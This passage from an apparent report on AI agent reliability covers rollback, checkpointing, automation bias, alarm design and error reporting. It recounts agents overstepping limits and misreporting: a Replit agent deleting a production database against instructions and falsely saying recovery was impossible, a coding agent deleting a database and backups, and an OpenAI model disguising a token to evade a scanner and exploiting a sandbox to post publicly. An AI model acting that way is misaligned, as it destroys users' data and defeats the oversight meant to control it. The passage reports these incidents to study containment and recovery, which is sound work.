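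The agent completes steps 1 and 2, but at step 3 the agency has no interpreter free. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a harness that retries a failed step only if the problem looks temporary, such as a busy server. Otherwise, the harness asks the model for an alternative, such as a second agency. If that fails too, it reverses the completed steps, starting with those that depend on others. Here it moves the appointment back to 3 March and then restores the patient's old file. Finally, it tells the model what failed and what it reversed, so that the model can make a new plan. The patient hasn't been told about any of these changes because the agent left the email until last.

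The reversal could fail if another patient had since taken the 3 March slot. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) raises this problem for agents that work in parallel, where undoing one agent's work must not undo another's. It proposes giving each task an identifier that accompanies every tool call, so that the software coordinating the agents can find everything a task changed. The software would then restore a saved version where a system keeps one and use a compensating action otherwise. The clinic's booking system could also hold the old slot until the whole task is complete.

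A different problem arises if the booking system moves the appointment but the connection drops before the agent receives confirmation. The agent then has no record of whether step 2 happened. Repeating it is harmless, since moving the appointment to 10 March twice has the same result as moving it once. But if the step had been a payment, repeating it could charge the patient twice. The usual solution is an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with a request and reuses if it repeats that request. If the server has already carried out a request with that label, it doesn't do so again.

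Sah and colleagues tested such lost confirmations on 12 tasks, mainly with two small Llama models. Without a fault, the agents succeeded in 83.5% of runs. In repeats of those successful runs with a lost confirmation, they succeeded in only 46.7%. Simple retries duplicated an effect, such as a charge, in 53.3% of all trials. Adding idempotency keys reduced this only to 45.4%, because three of the 12 tasks used services that recognised them. On those three, the agents recovered every time without duplicates.

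The low recovery rate therefore depends heavily on the services and on the retry rule, which was to repeat a failed request up to three times whatever the error. A more capable model under the same rule could still charge a customer twice. An agent can avoid this without a key by checking whether the payment went through before retrying.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving a checkpoint takes time, but so does repeating the work since the last one. Let *C* be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, *M* the average time between errors, and *T* the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the time. Each error destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs a further share *T*/(2*M*). The total is lowest when the two shares are equal, which gives

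*T* = √(2 × *C* × *M*)

*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) traces this approximation to a 1974 paper by Young. If a checkpoint takes one minute and errors occur every 200 minutes on average, the best interval is √400 = 20 minutes.

| Interval | Time spent saving | Time lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 20 minutes | 5% | 5% | 10% |
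| 40 minutes | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |

The total changes slowly near the best interval, so a rough estimate of *M* is enough. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a language model on 504 processors. A failure occurred every 56 hours on average, and saving took between 18 and 32 seconds. In the last phase, the engineers saved every 81.5 minutes, 1.4 times the best interval. Saving and lost work together took up 1.82% of the time, compared with a minimum of 1.72%.

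For agents, the best interval can be shorter. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers an agent whose work is checked only at the end of each segment, so an error means redoing the whole segment instead of half. This removes the factor of 2 from the formula. If a check takes as much work as one step and errors occur every 200 steps, the agent should check its work about every 14 steps.

### Errors found too late

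The formula assumes that the system detects an error almost as soon as it occurs. Suppose the system saves checkpoints at minutes 0 and 20, an error occurs at minute 15, and the system detects it at minute 25. The checkpoint from minute 20 already contains the error, so the system has to return to the one from minute 0. *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) shows that keeping the two most recent checkpoints is enough if detection never takes longer than the interval between checkpoints.

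When detection can take longer, the system needs more of them. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, calculated the risk that an error is older than every checkpoint the system has kept. If it keeps *k* checkpoints and detection takes *D* minutes on average, with delays that follow an exponential distribution, the risk for each detected error is at most

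e^(−(*k* − 1) × *T*/*D*)

With checkpoints every 20 minutes and an average delay of 30 minutes, this limit is 51% for two checkpoints, 7% for five and 0.2% for ten. A system with room for only five could save every 40 minutes instead. The risk would fall to 0.5%, but saving and lost work would take up 12.5% of the time, up from 10%.

Aupy and colleagues found that late detection hardly changes the best interval between checkpoints if there is room to store them all, because the delay adds the same lost time to each error no matter how often the system saves. The 2024 paper, which maximises the share of time a system is available, finds that slow detection makes the best interval longer. Under either analysis, deleting old checkpoints too early can make recovery impossible.

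It may also be unclear which checkpoint is the last clean one. Aupy and colleagues propose checking the state just before saving it, which guarantees a clean checkpoint if the check catches every error. Checks on language models don't catch every error. The translation tool's checks, for example, miss 40% of errors, so a checkpoint that passed them could still contain one.

Agents often make errors long before the consequences appear. In the question-answering runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom appeared after another 67% of the run. In a run of 50 steps, that would put the error at step 9 and the symptom at about step 42. If the harness had saved a checkpoint every ten steps, all four checkpoints saved before the symptom appeared would contain the error, and the agent would have to start again from the beginning.

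Going back that far also discards good work. Suppose the office finds that someone added the wrong meaning of the dialect word to the tool's glossary three weeks ago. Restoring the old glossary would remove every correct entry added since then. The office would do better to fix the one entry, search the log for letters that used it, and send corrections to their recipients.

### Undo systems built for agents

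In GoEX (2024), Patil and colleagues argued for building undo into the software that runs an agent's actions. They proposed letting an agent act without prior approval when a person could inspect the result and reverse it. If a service has no undo, the software can sometimes create one, for example by copying an email before deleting it. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, they proposed narrowly limiting the agent's permissions. Because keeping every past state would take a lot of resources, they suggested grouping actions and saving a state for each group.

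STRATUS, a 2025 system of agents for repairing cloud services, automates the decision to undo a repair. As *POLAR* (2026) describes it, STRATUS divides repairs into limited transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. It lists its actions and measures the severity of the problem with a single number. Depending on that number, it either keeps the changes or has an "undo agent" reverse them. This can fail if the number doesn't reflect all the harm. For example, if it measured only whether a service was running, a repair that restarted the service but lost customers' data would look like a success. *POLAR* objects that people can inspect such a rollback only after the actions have run. Its own system works out the recovery steps in advance and shows them to the person who approves the action.

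*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed results. It describes a system that saves an agent's context and working files together at each step. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note.

In one task, the agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, including six that were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which replaced the six files with valid images. The researchers compared three ways to continue:

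- An agent that carried on from there created new malformed files, but they didn't match the originals. It met nine of the ten requirements.
- An agent that started again from the beginning got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library. After 26 restarts it met eight requirements.
- An agent that used AgentRewind returned to the point just before the cataloguing. It kept the repairs, got the original files back, and had a note warning it about the setting. It met all ten.

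GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of 82 engineering tasks when it could only carry on, and 87.8% when it could also rewind using AgentRewind. When each of 50 stuck runs was continued both ways, carrying on rescued 8% of them and rewinding rescued 30%.

Partial rollback could be worse than none. Success fell to 43.9% when the researchers restored the agent's context but not its files, which left it with false beliefs about its surroundings. Success was 51.2% when they restored both but left out the note, without which an agent can repeat its mistake. A note can also become false after a rollback, for example if it mentions a file that no longer exists. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) criticises AgentRewind for not dealing with this.

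The test conditions were also favourable. After each submission, the agent learned which requirement it had failed, but it may not get that signal in ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which another team designed, success rose by less, from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind can't reverse anything outside the working folder, such as a request to another service. Few systems can reverse anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some kind of rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

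### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database (the live database a business runs on) belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was permanently lost, but Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked.

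The instruction didn't contain the error because the agent still had permission to delete the data. The data could be recovered because the saved copy didn't depend on the agent or on its account of what was possible. Vanlightly argues that whatever caused an agent's error can also prevent it from repairing the damage. In another case he describes, Google's Gemini CLI agent failed to create a folder but proceeded as if it had succeeded. It then "moved" a user's files there one by one, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse this, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed.

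The backups offered less protection at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token that PocketOS hadn't realised could delete volumes.

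TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent had been working in a staging environment, separate from the live system, but the token it used gave access to both. Railway's interface let a single command delete a volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so one error could destroy both. The founder, Jer Crane, blamed these arrangements more than the model.

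Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS began to rebuild its records by hand. The Verge says the data was eventually recovered, but warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account. A token limited to the staging environment would have contained the error, and a backup that the token couldn't delete would have made recovery much faster.

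### Pausing a model that got round its restrictions

A developer can also contain errors by withdrawing a whole system from use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that the company built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave some of its staff access and monitored the model's use. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when an obstacle blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

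In one case, a security scanner blocked a model after detecting an access token in its code. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them when the code ran. It stated openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A control that checked each action separately could approve every step, even though no one would have approved the result.

OpenAI paused internal use, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole trace for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

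OpenAI then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and that everything they missed was low severity. The company restored limited internal access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

OpenAI's account shows that a pause can give a developer time to repair a system, but it is weak evidence of how well the repair worked, because OpenAI gives no detection rates and judged the severity of the misses itself. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to shut down every process on the machine that the model had permission to stop. The command did no damage only because it timed out before running.

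### Information that people have already read

In one of the incidents at OpenAI, a model publicly posted a faster way to train a small language model, which no pause could reverse. It had found the method as part of a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. Its instructions were to post the result only on the company's internal chat, but the competition's rules called for posting results on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those instead. To do so, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet.

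OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other competitors had already read it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same task. The model found the post and used the method. Closing the post may have kept some people from seeing it, but those who had already read it could still use the method.

The remedy for a disclosure depends on the kind of information. If an agent publishes a password, the office can change it so that the old one no longer works. But if the agent sends a patient's medical record to the wrong person, nothing can make the record secret again. The office can only take compensating actions, such as warning the patient and asking the recipient to delete the record.

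The correction to a false statement has to reach everyone who relied on the statement. Suppose the office sends a wrong translation to three people, and each forwards it to two more. Nine people have read it, but the office's log lists only three. Some of them may also have acted on it before the correction arrives, as can happen when a false intelligence report is withdrawn.

The "unsend" button in some email programs works by holding each message in a staging area for a short time before sending it, so it stops a message before anyone has read it rather than undoing the effects afterwards. The translation office could likewise hold its letters for an hour, but it could stop a faulty letter only if someone noticed the error within that time.

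## How reliably operators notice errors

In the worked example, 80 wrong translations a week get past the tool's checks, and operators notice 40 of them. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI-generated content. This matters because the usual argument for letting a fallible system do important work is that a person reviews its outputs and can overrule it.

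For a reviewer to make a system safe, five things have to be true:

- The reviewer has evidence that could show the output to be wrong.
- The reviewer has time to examine it.
- The reviewer has the skill to judge it.
- The reviewer is inclined to doubt the machine when the evidence warrants it.
- The reviewer has the authority to stop the output.

If each of these five conditions held for 87% of errors, independently of the others, all five would hold for about half of the errors (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). In the worked example, operators also notice half of the errors.

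### Automation bias and what resembles it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Suppose a translated letter tells a patient that an appointment is "cancelled", but the next line gives a new date for it. An operator who notices the conflict but approves the letter because the tool is usually right shows automation bias.

Operators might also approve a wrong letter for other reasons:

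- **Justified trust.** The letter has no second line, and the tool has been right about 99.5% of similar letters. Approving it is reasonable, although it turns out to be wrong.
- **A lapse of vigilance.** After 300 correct letters, the operator has stopped reading to the end.
- **Loss of skill.** The operator once knew the dialect word for "postponed" but has forgotten it after years of leaving it to the tool.

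Telling operators to be more sceptical might reduce automation bias, but it can't restore a forgotten word. Where their trust is justified, this advice mostly leads them to reject correct letters.

Many researchers use the term more broadly. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also apply it to people monitoring the machine less. They distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

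The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to rely on it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

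### Evidence, time and skill

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people use advice in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from features such as tail shape whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, the person then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong, and it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

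People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

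These figures measure how willing people were to follow advice, not how often it misled them, because about half of the advice was correct. In the hardest rounds, a feature was completely hidden, so nobody could check the recommendation by looking at the aircraft, and trusting it could have been justified.

Kahn and colleagues measured errors more directly in 2025. They gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the advice themselves. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the survey group. These figures are adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores.

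Both rates probably understate how persuasive the advice was. They appear to include rounds in which the person's first answer was already wrong, so the advice could not have turned a right answer into a wrong one. This would matter more for the public, who got 52% of the practice rounds right, than for the cadets, who got 77%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education made them less susceptible, but the comparison can't establish this because the two groups differed in other ways and took the survey three years apart.

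*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but it did seem to make the resulting errors more severe. The number of cases was too small to rule out an effect on frequency. Reviewers can also be short of time simply because there is too much to review. If the translation office spent one minute on each of the 9,880 outputs that pass the tool's checks, it would need 165 hours a week, or about four full-time reviewers.

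*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. This is a problem for human review because those are often the outputs an organisation most wants a person to examine.

### What wrong advice does to professionals

Professionals have more skill than survey respondents, but wrong advice can still mislead them badly. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

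| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the damage, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course covering how to evaluate AI output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The errors lowered the average score for diagnostic reasoning by 14.0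 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and the share of correct leading diagnoses by 18.3 points. If these averages cover all six cases, the loss on the three cases with errors was about twice as large.

Participants could choose whether to consult the AI's advice, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which it was worse, with wrong AI recommendations reducing accuracy below baseline.

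Other professionals did better. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology an AI assistant called CORA, which shows sources with its answers. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and could revise their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They kept the right answer in 65% of the 48 cases where they were initially right and CORA was wrong.

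*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the most reassuring result. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 of those errors (10%) met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

These studies differ in too many ways to give a single rate at which professionals notice errors. In the lung trial, the mistakes were the AI's own, and some may have been obvious to a specialist. In the mammography and Pakistani studies, the researchers chose the errors and made up to half of the advice wrong. Real errors are usually rarer, which could make operators less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

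A more accurate tool could therefore reduce the share of its errors that operators notice. Suppose the translation office halves the number of errors that reach operators, from 80 to 40, but operators then notice 25% of them instead of 50%. The number that pass into use falls from 40 to 30. It would have fallen to 20 if operators had still noticed half.

### The Patriot accidents

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its Identification Friend or Foe system, which is supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid.

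The crews had little chance to judge whether the system was right. They couldn't check a distant aircraft by eye, so they depended heavily on the system that had made the error. Waiting for better evidence was also dangerous, because a real missile could have hit them or the forces they were protecting. A more sceptical operator might have doubted the system but would still have had little basis for overruling it.

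Crews could formally decline to fire, but Horowitz and Kahn say that established practice in the organisation favoured the automated settings. Authority to stop a system is less useful if using it means departing from normal procedure within seconds. Kahn and colleagues say of military AI more generally that when standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from decisions made higher up, and the operator may not be biased.

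Human approval is therefore weak evidence that a decision was safe. To give the crew a real choice, the military would have had to arrange beforehand either an independent source of identification or a rule for what to do when the crew couldn't confirm a target. A rule to hold fire would protect friendly aircraft but might let a real missile through.

### Why operators ignore alarms

An alarm can direct a reviewer's limited time to the outputs that need it. But when errors are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms.

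Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 items, 100 of which contain errors. It catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct items, so it raises 90 real alarms and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real. An operator who checks them will therefore find no error most of the time, even though the monitor catches 90% of errors.

If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, the operators spend 49 hours on them and find one real error for every 32 minutes of work. This may be worthwhile if an error could cancel someone's operation, but not if it is a misplaced comma. Almost one in five runs of ten alarms will contain no real error. Operators who start dismissing alarms without looking will be right 85% of the time, so their experience will seem to justify ignoring the monitor.

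| Errors in 10,000 items | Share of errors caught | Correct items flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 100 | 60% | 0.5% | 60 | 50 | 55% |
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The monitor that catches only 60% of errors may be the better choice. If operators investigate all of its alarms but only a random third of the more sensitive monitor's, they will find 60 errors with the first and 30 with the second. If the system being monitored improves but the monitor doesn't, the number of alarms barely changes, but almost all of them are false (bottom row).

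The absence of an alarm is much more informative. In the original case, only 10 of the 9,415 items without an alarm contain errors, or about 0.1%. Operators who skip those items are justified in trusting the monitor, even though they will miss all ten errors. If those errors could do serious harm, the office needs another check, because asking operators to stay alert for errors that occur about once in 940 items is unlikely to be enough.

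### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One proposed remedy for automation bias is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. This prevents anchoring, in which people start from the machine's answer and adjust too little.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. In both, the AI and the clinician each analysed a written case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average and those who judged first scored 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The three-point difference was not statistically significant, and the study was designed to detect only differences of about ten points. But on final diagnoses and next steps,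 clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

This result counts against judging before seeing the AI's analysis as a general way to improve performance. But the AI scored 87% on its own, so anchoring on its analysis usually helped. The main reason to judge first is to guard against wrong advice, and the trial doesn't show which order is better when the AI is wrong.

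Recording a first judgment also shows when advice does harm, because researchers can compare clinicians' answers from before and after they consult the AI. In the group that judged first, scores for diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after the consultation.

The AI could also anchor on the clinician. In a sample of cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. An office that wants two independent opinions should therefore keep the clinician and the AI from seeing each other's analysis until both are complete.

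### Sources, explanations and warning lights

Showing sources gives the reviewer evidence to check. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to rate whether each source CORA displayed supported its answer. CORA was right on 93% of questions when most raters found at least one supporting source, and on 66% otherwise.

Physicians relied on sources that seemed to support CORA's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no source supporting CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they saw one.

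Every physician saw sources, so these figures don't show that displaying them caused the errors. The numbers are also small, and a physician who was already losing confidence in an answer may have read CORA's sources more generously. Still, the pattern suggests that although showing sources helps reviewers reject unsupported claims, it makes an error more convincing when the sources appear to support it.

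AI explanations also have a poor record of helping operators notice errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. An explanation may repeat the mistake in an answer if the same model produced both.

A warning from another system has shown more promise. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with deliberate errors in its recommendations for three of them. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average assessment of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence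 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The traffic light may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors by hand, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes in ordinary use, and if three models share an error, the light beside it could be green.

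### Planting known errors

Airports measure how well screeners notice weapons by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The software records whether the screener reacts, then displays a message that the weapon was a test. An office could test its operators the same way by adding known errors to the AI outputs they review.

Planted errors can help estimate how many real errors operators miss. Suppose the translation office plants 20 errors a week for ten weeks, and operators notice 100 of the 200. If they also notice 40 real errors a week, then an estimated 40/0.5 = 80 real errors reach them each week, and they miss about 40. Given the statistical uncertainty in the noticing rate, the range for the weekly total is about 70 to 93.

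The estimate is accurate only if planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. If the office plants only missing numbers, operators may catch 90% of them while missing every error in the garbled dialect. The office would then calculate that 44 errors a week reach its operators when the true number is 80. It can reduce this problem by planting copies of errors that customers discovered later, and by estimating a separate noticing rate for each type of error. It also has to remove every planted error before the letter goes out, including those nobody noticed.

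Planting errors may also keep operators attentive, because they meet errors more often and learn straight away when they have missed one. The office could check this by planting errors for only some operators during the month, then comparing the two groups on a short test with planted errors at the end. However, operators may learn to recognise the planted errors and look for those instead of real ones.

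### Which cases to send to people

A human reviewer, like a model that re-reads its own work, can make correct outputs wrong. Suppose an operator corrects half of the wrong outputs she reviews and introduces errors into 1% of the correct ones. If she reviewed all 10,000 outputs before any other check, she would fix 100 errors but introduce 98. If she reviewed only the 500 outputs with the lowest confidence, she would fix 50 and introduce 4.

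An essay in the medical journal JAMA argues, according to Medical Economics, that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people and AI working together. This can happen when people can't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule. The trial by Everett and colleagues is consistent with this claim but doesn't establish it, because the AI alone didn't score significantly differently from clinicians who used it.

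A person can still improve on a more accurate machine when the person has information the machine lacks. A translator who can phone the clinic to ask whether an appointment is cancelled or postponed has better evidence than the tool, even if the tool is more accurate on average. The office should therefore send its operators cases where they can get such evidence, as well as cases where the tool's output is uncertain.

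Operators who saw only doubtful cases would miss the tool's confident errors, including the 30 dialect letters in its most confident group of 8,000. The office could add a random sample of 200 letters a week from that group. If operators noticed half of the dialect errors they saw, they would have about a 31% chance of noticing at least one each week, and about 78% over four weeks.

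## How operators report mistakes, and what goes unreported

In the worked example, operators notice 40 wrong translations a week but report only 10. Reporting takes time and may reflect badly on the operator, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The developer can learn more from some kinds of reports than from others.

### Five kinds of report

Suppose the tool again mistranslates the dialect word for "postponed" as "cancelled". An operator or a clinic could tell the developer in several ways.

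| Kind of report | Example | What it tells the developer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | The operator clicks "thumbs down" | Somebody disliked the output | What was wrong with it, if anything |
| Correction | The operator replaces "cancelled" with "postponed" | Which wording the operator preferred | Whether the first wording was false or just clumsy |
| Error report | The operator writes that the tool misread a dialect word | What was wrong and how the operator knew | How often it happens |
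| Near-miss report | The operator adds that she caught the error only because the next line gave a new date | How the error was caught, and how easily it could have got through | What harm would have followed |
| Formal incident notice | The clinic writes that a patient missed an operation because of the letter | What harm occurred and to whom | Often the cause, if the clinic writes early |

Ratings and corrections take operators little effort, so developers get many of them and can use them to train models. But a user might click "thumbs down" on a correct answer because they did not like it.

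A near miss is an error caught before it did harm. All 40 errors that the operators notice each week are near misses, so the office can learn from far more near misses than incidents. A near-miss report can also show that a safeguard depends on luck. In the example, the next line happened to give a new date, but another letter with the same mistake might not.

### What a usable report contains

A developer who receives only "the translation was wrong" can't reproduce the error. A usable report contains six things:

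- **The input.** The original letter, or at least the passage around the dialect word.
- **The output.** The exact translation, because the tool may produce a different one next time.
- **The version.** The model, the settings and the time of the request.
- **The context.** The kind of document, any instructions to the tool, and the glossary it used.
- **The operator's reason.** "In this dialect the word means postponed, and the clinic confirmed it" is much stronger evidence than "sounds odd".
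- **The consequence.** Whether the operator caught the error in time, and who acted on it if not.

The time matters because a model's name may not identify what the user received. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests for one model to wrongly configured servers, so two users of that model on the same day could get answers of different quality.

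The developer may also be unable to look up the input and output. Anthropic says its privacy controls restrict engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it made the faults harder to reproduce. Similarly, a translation office can remove names and addresses from a patient's letter before reporting an error, but it has to keep the words that caused the error.

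### How aviation collects near misses

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976, is the usual model for near-miss reporting. It was a response to an airliner crash near Washington in December 1974 that killed all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

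The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Many pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA had NASA receive the reports instead.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what happened. Analysts read it and may phone the reporter for details. They then date-stamp the part of the form with the reporter's name, return it to the reporter, and remove identifying details from the rest. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and puts anonymised reports in a public database.

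FAA rules prohibit the agency from using these reports to punish the reporter, except in cases of accidents and crimes, which the promise of confidentiality doesn't cover. The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way, for example from radar. It can then record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the reporter meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
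- The FAA has not found the reporter in violation in the previous five years.
- The reporter can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days.

Limited immunity gives pilots a reason to report, and to do it quickly, whereas confidentiality only removes a reason to stay silent. The immunity does not protect anyone who breaks rules on purpose. Both promises are easier to believe because the separate body, NASA, has no power to suspend a licence.

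The design has two drawbacks. Once NASA has returned the reporter's name, nobody can ask that person follow-up questions. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also doesn't measure how often something happens. A rise could mean more near misses or more willingness to report them.

Like pilots, operators of AI tools can expose their own mistakes by reporting errors. A translator who approves an AI-translated letter and later spots an error can't report it without revealing that she missed it. If her report goes to the manager who assesses her work, it is safer for her to say nothing. The office could have someone outside her line of management receive the reports and pass them on without her name.

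### How much medicine leaves unreported

Medical researchers have measured under-reporting for decades. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared doctors' voluntary reports with the number of harmful reactions estimated by other means. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Doctors didn't reliably report serious reactions more often. In hospital studies of serious or severe reactions, the median under-reporting rate was still 95%.

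These figures combine reactions that doctors never recognised with reactions they recognised but didn't report. The comparable under-reporting rate in the worked example is 87.5%, because operators report 10 of the 80 errors that reach them. At the median rate in medicine, the developer would receive about five reports a week instead of ten.

Hospitals miss many other kinds of harm. The inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2012 that hospital staff had not entered 86% of harmful events into incident reporting systems. In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), the same office found that hospitals had not recorded about half. The two reviews used different samples and methods, so they don't establish that reporting improved.

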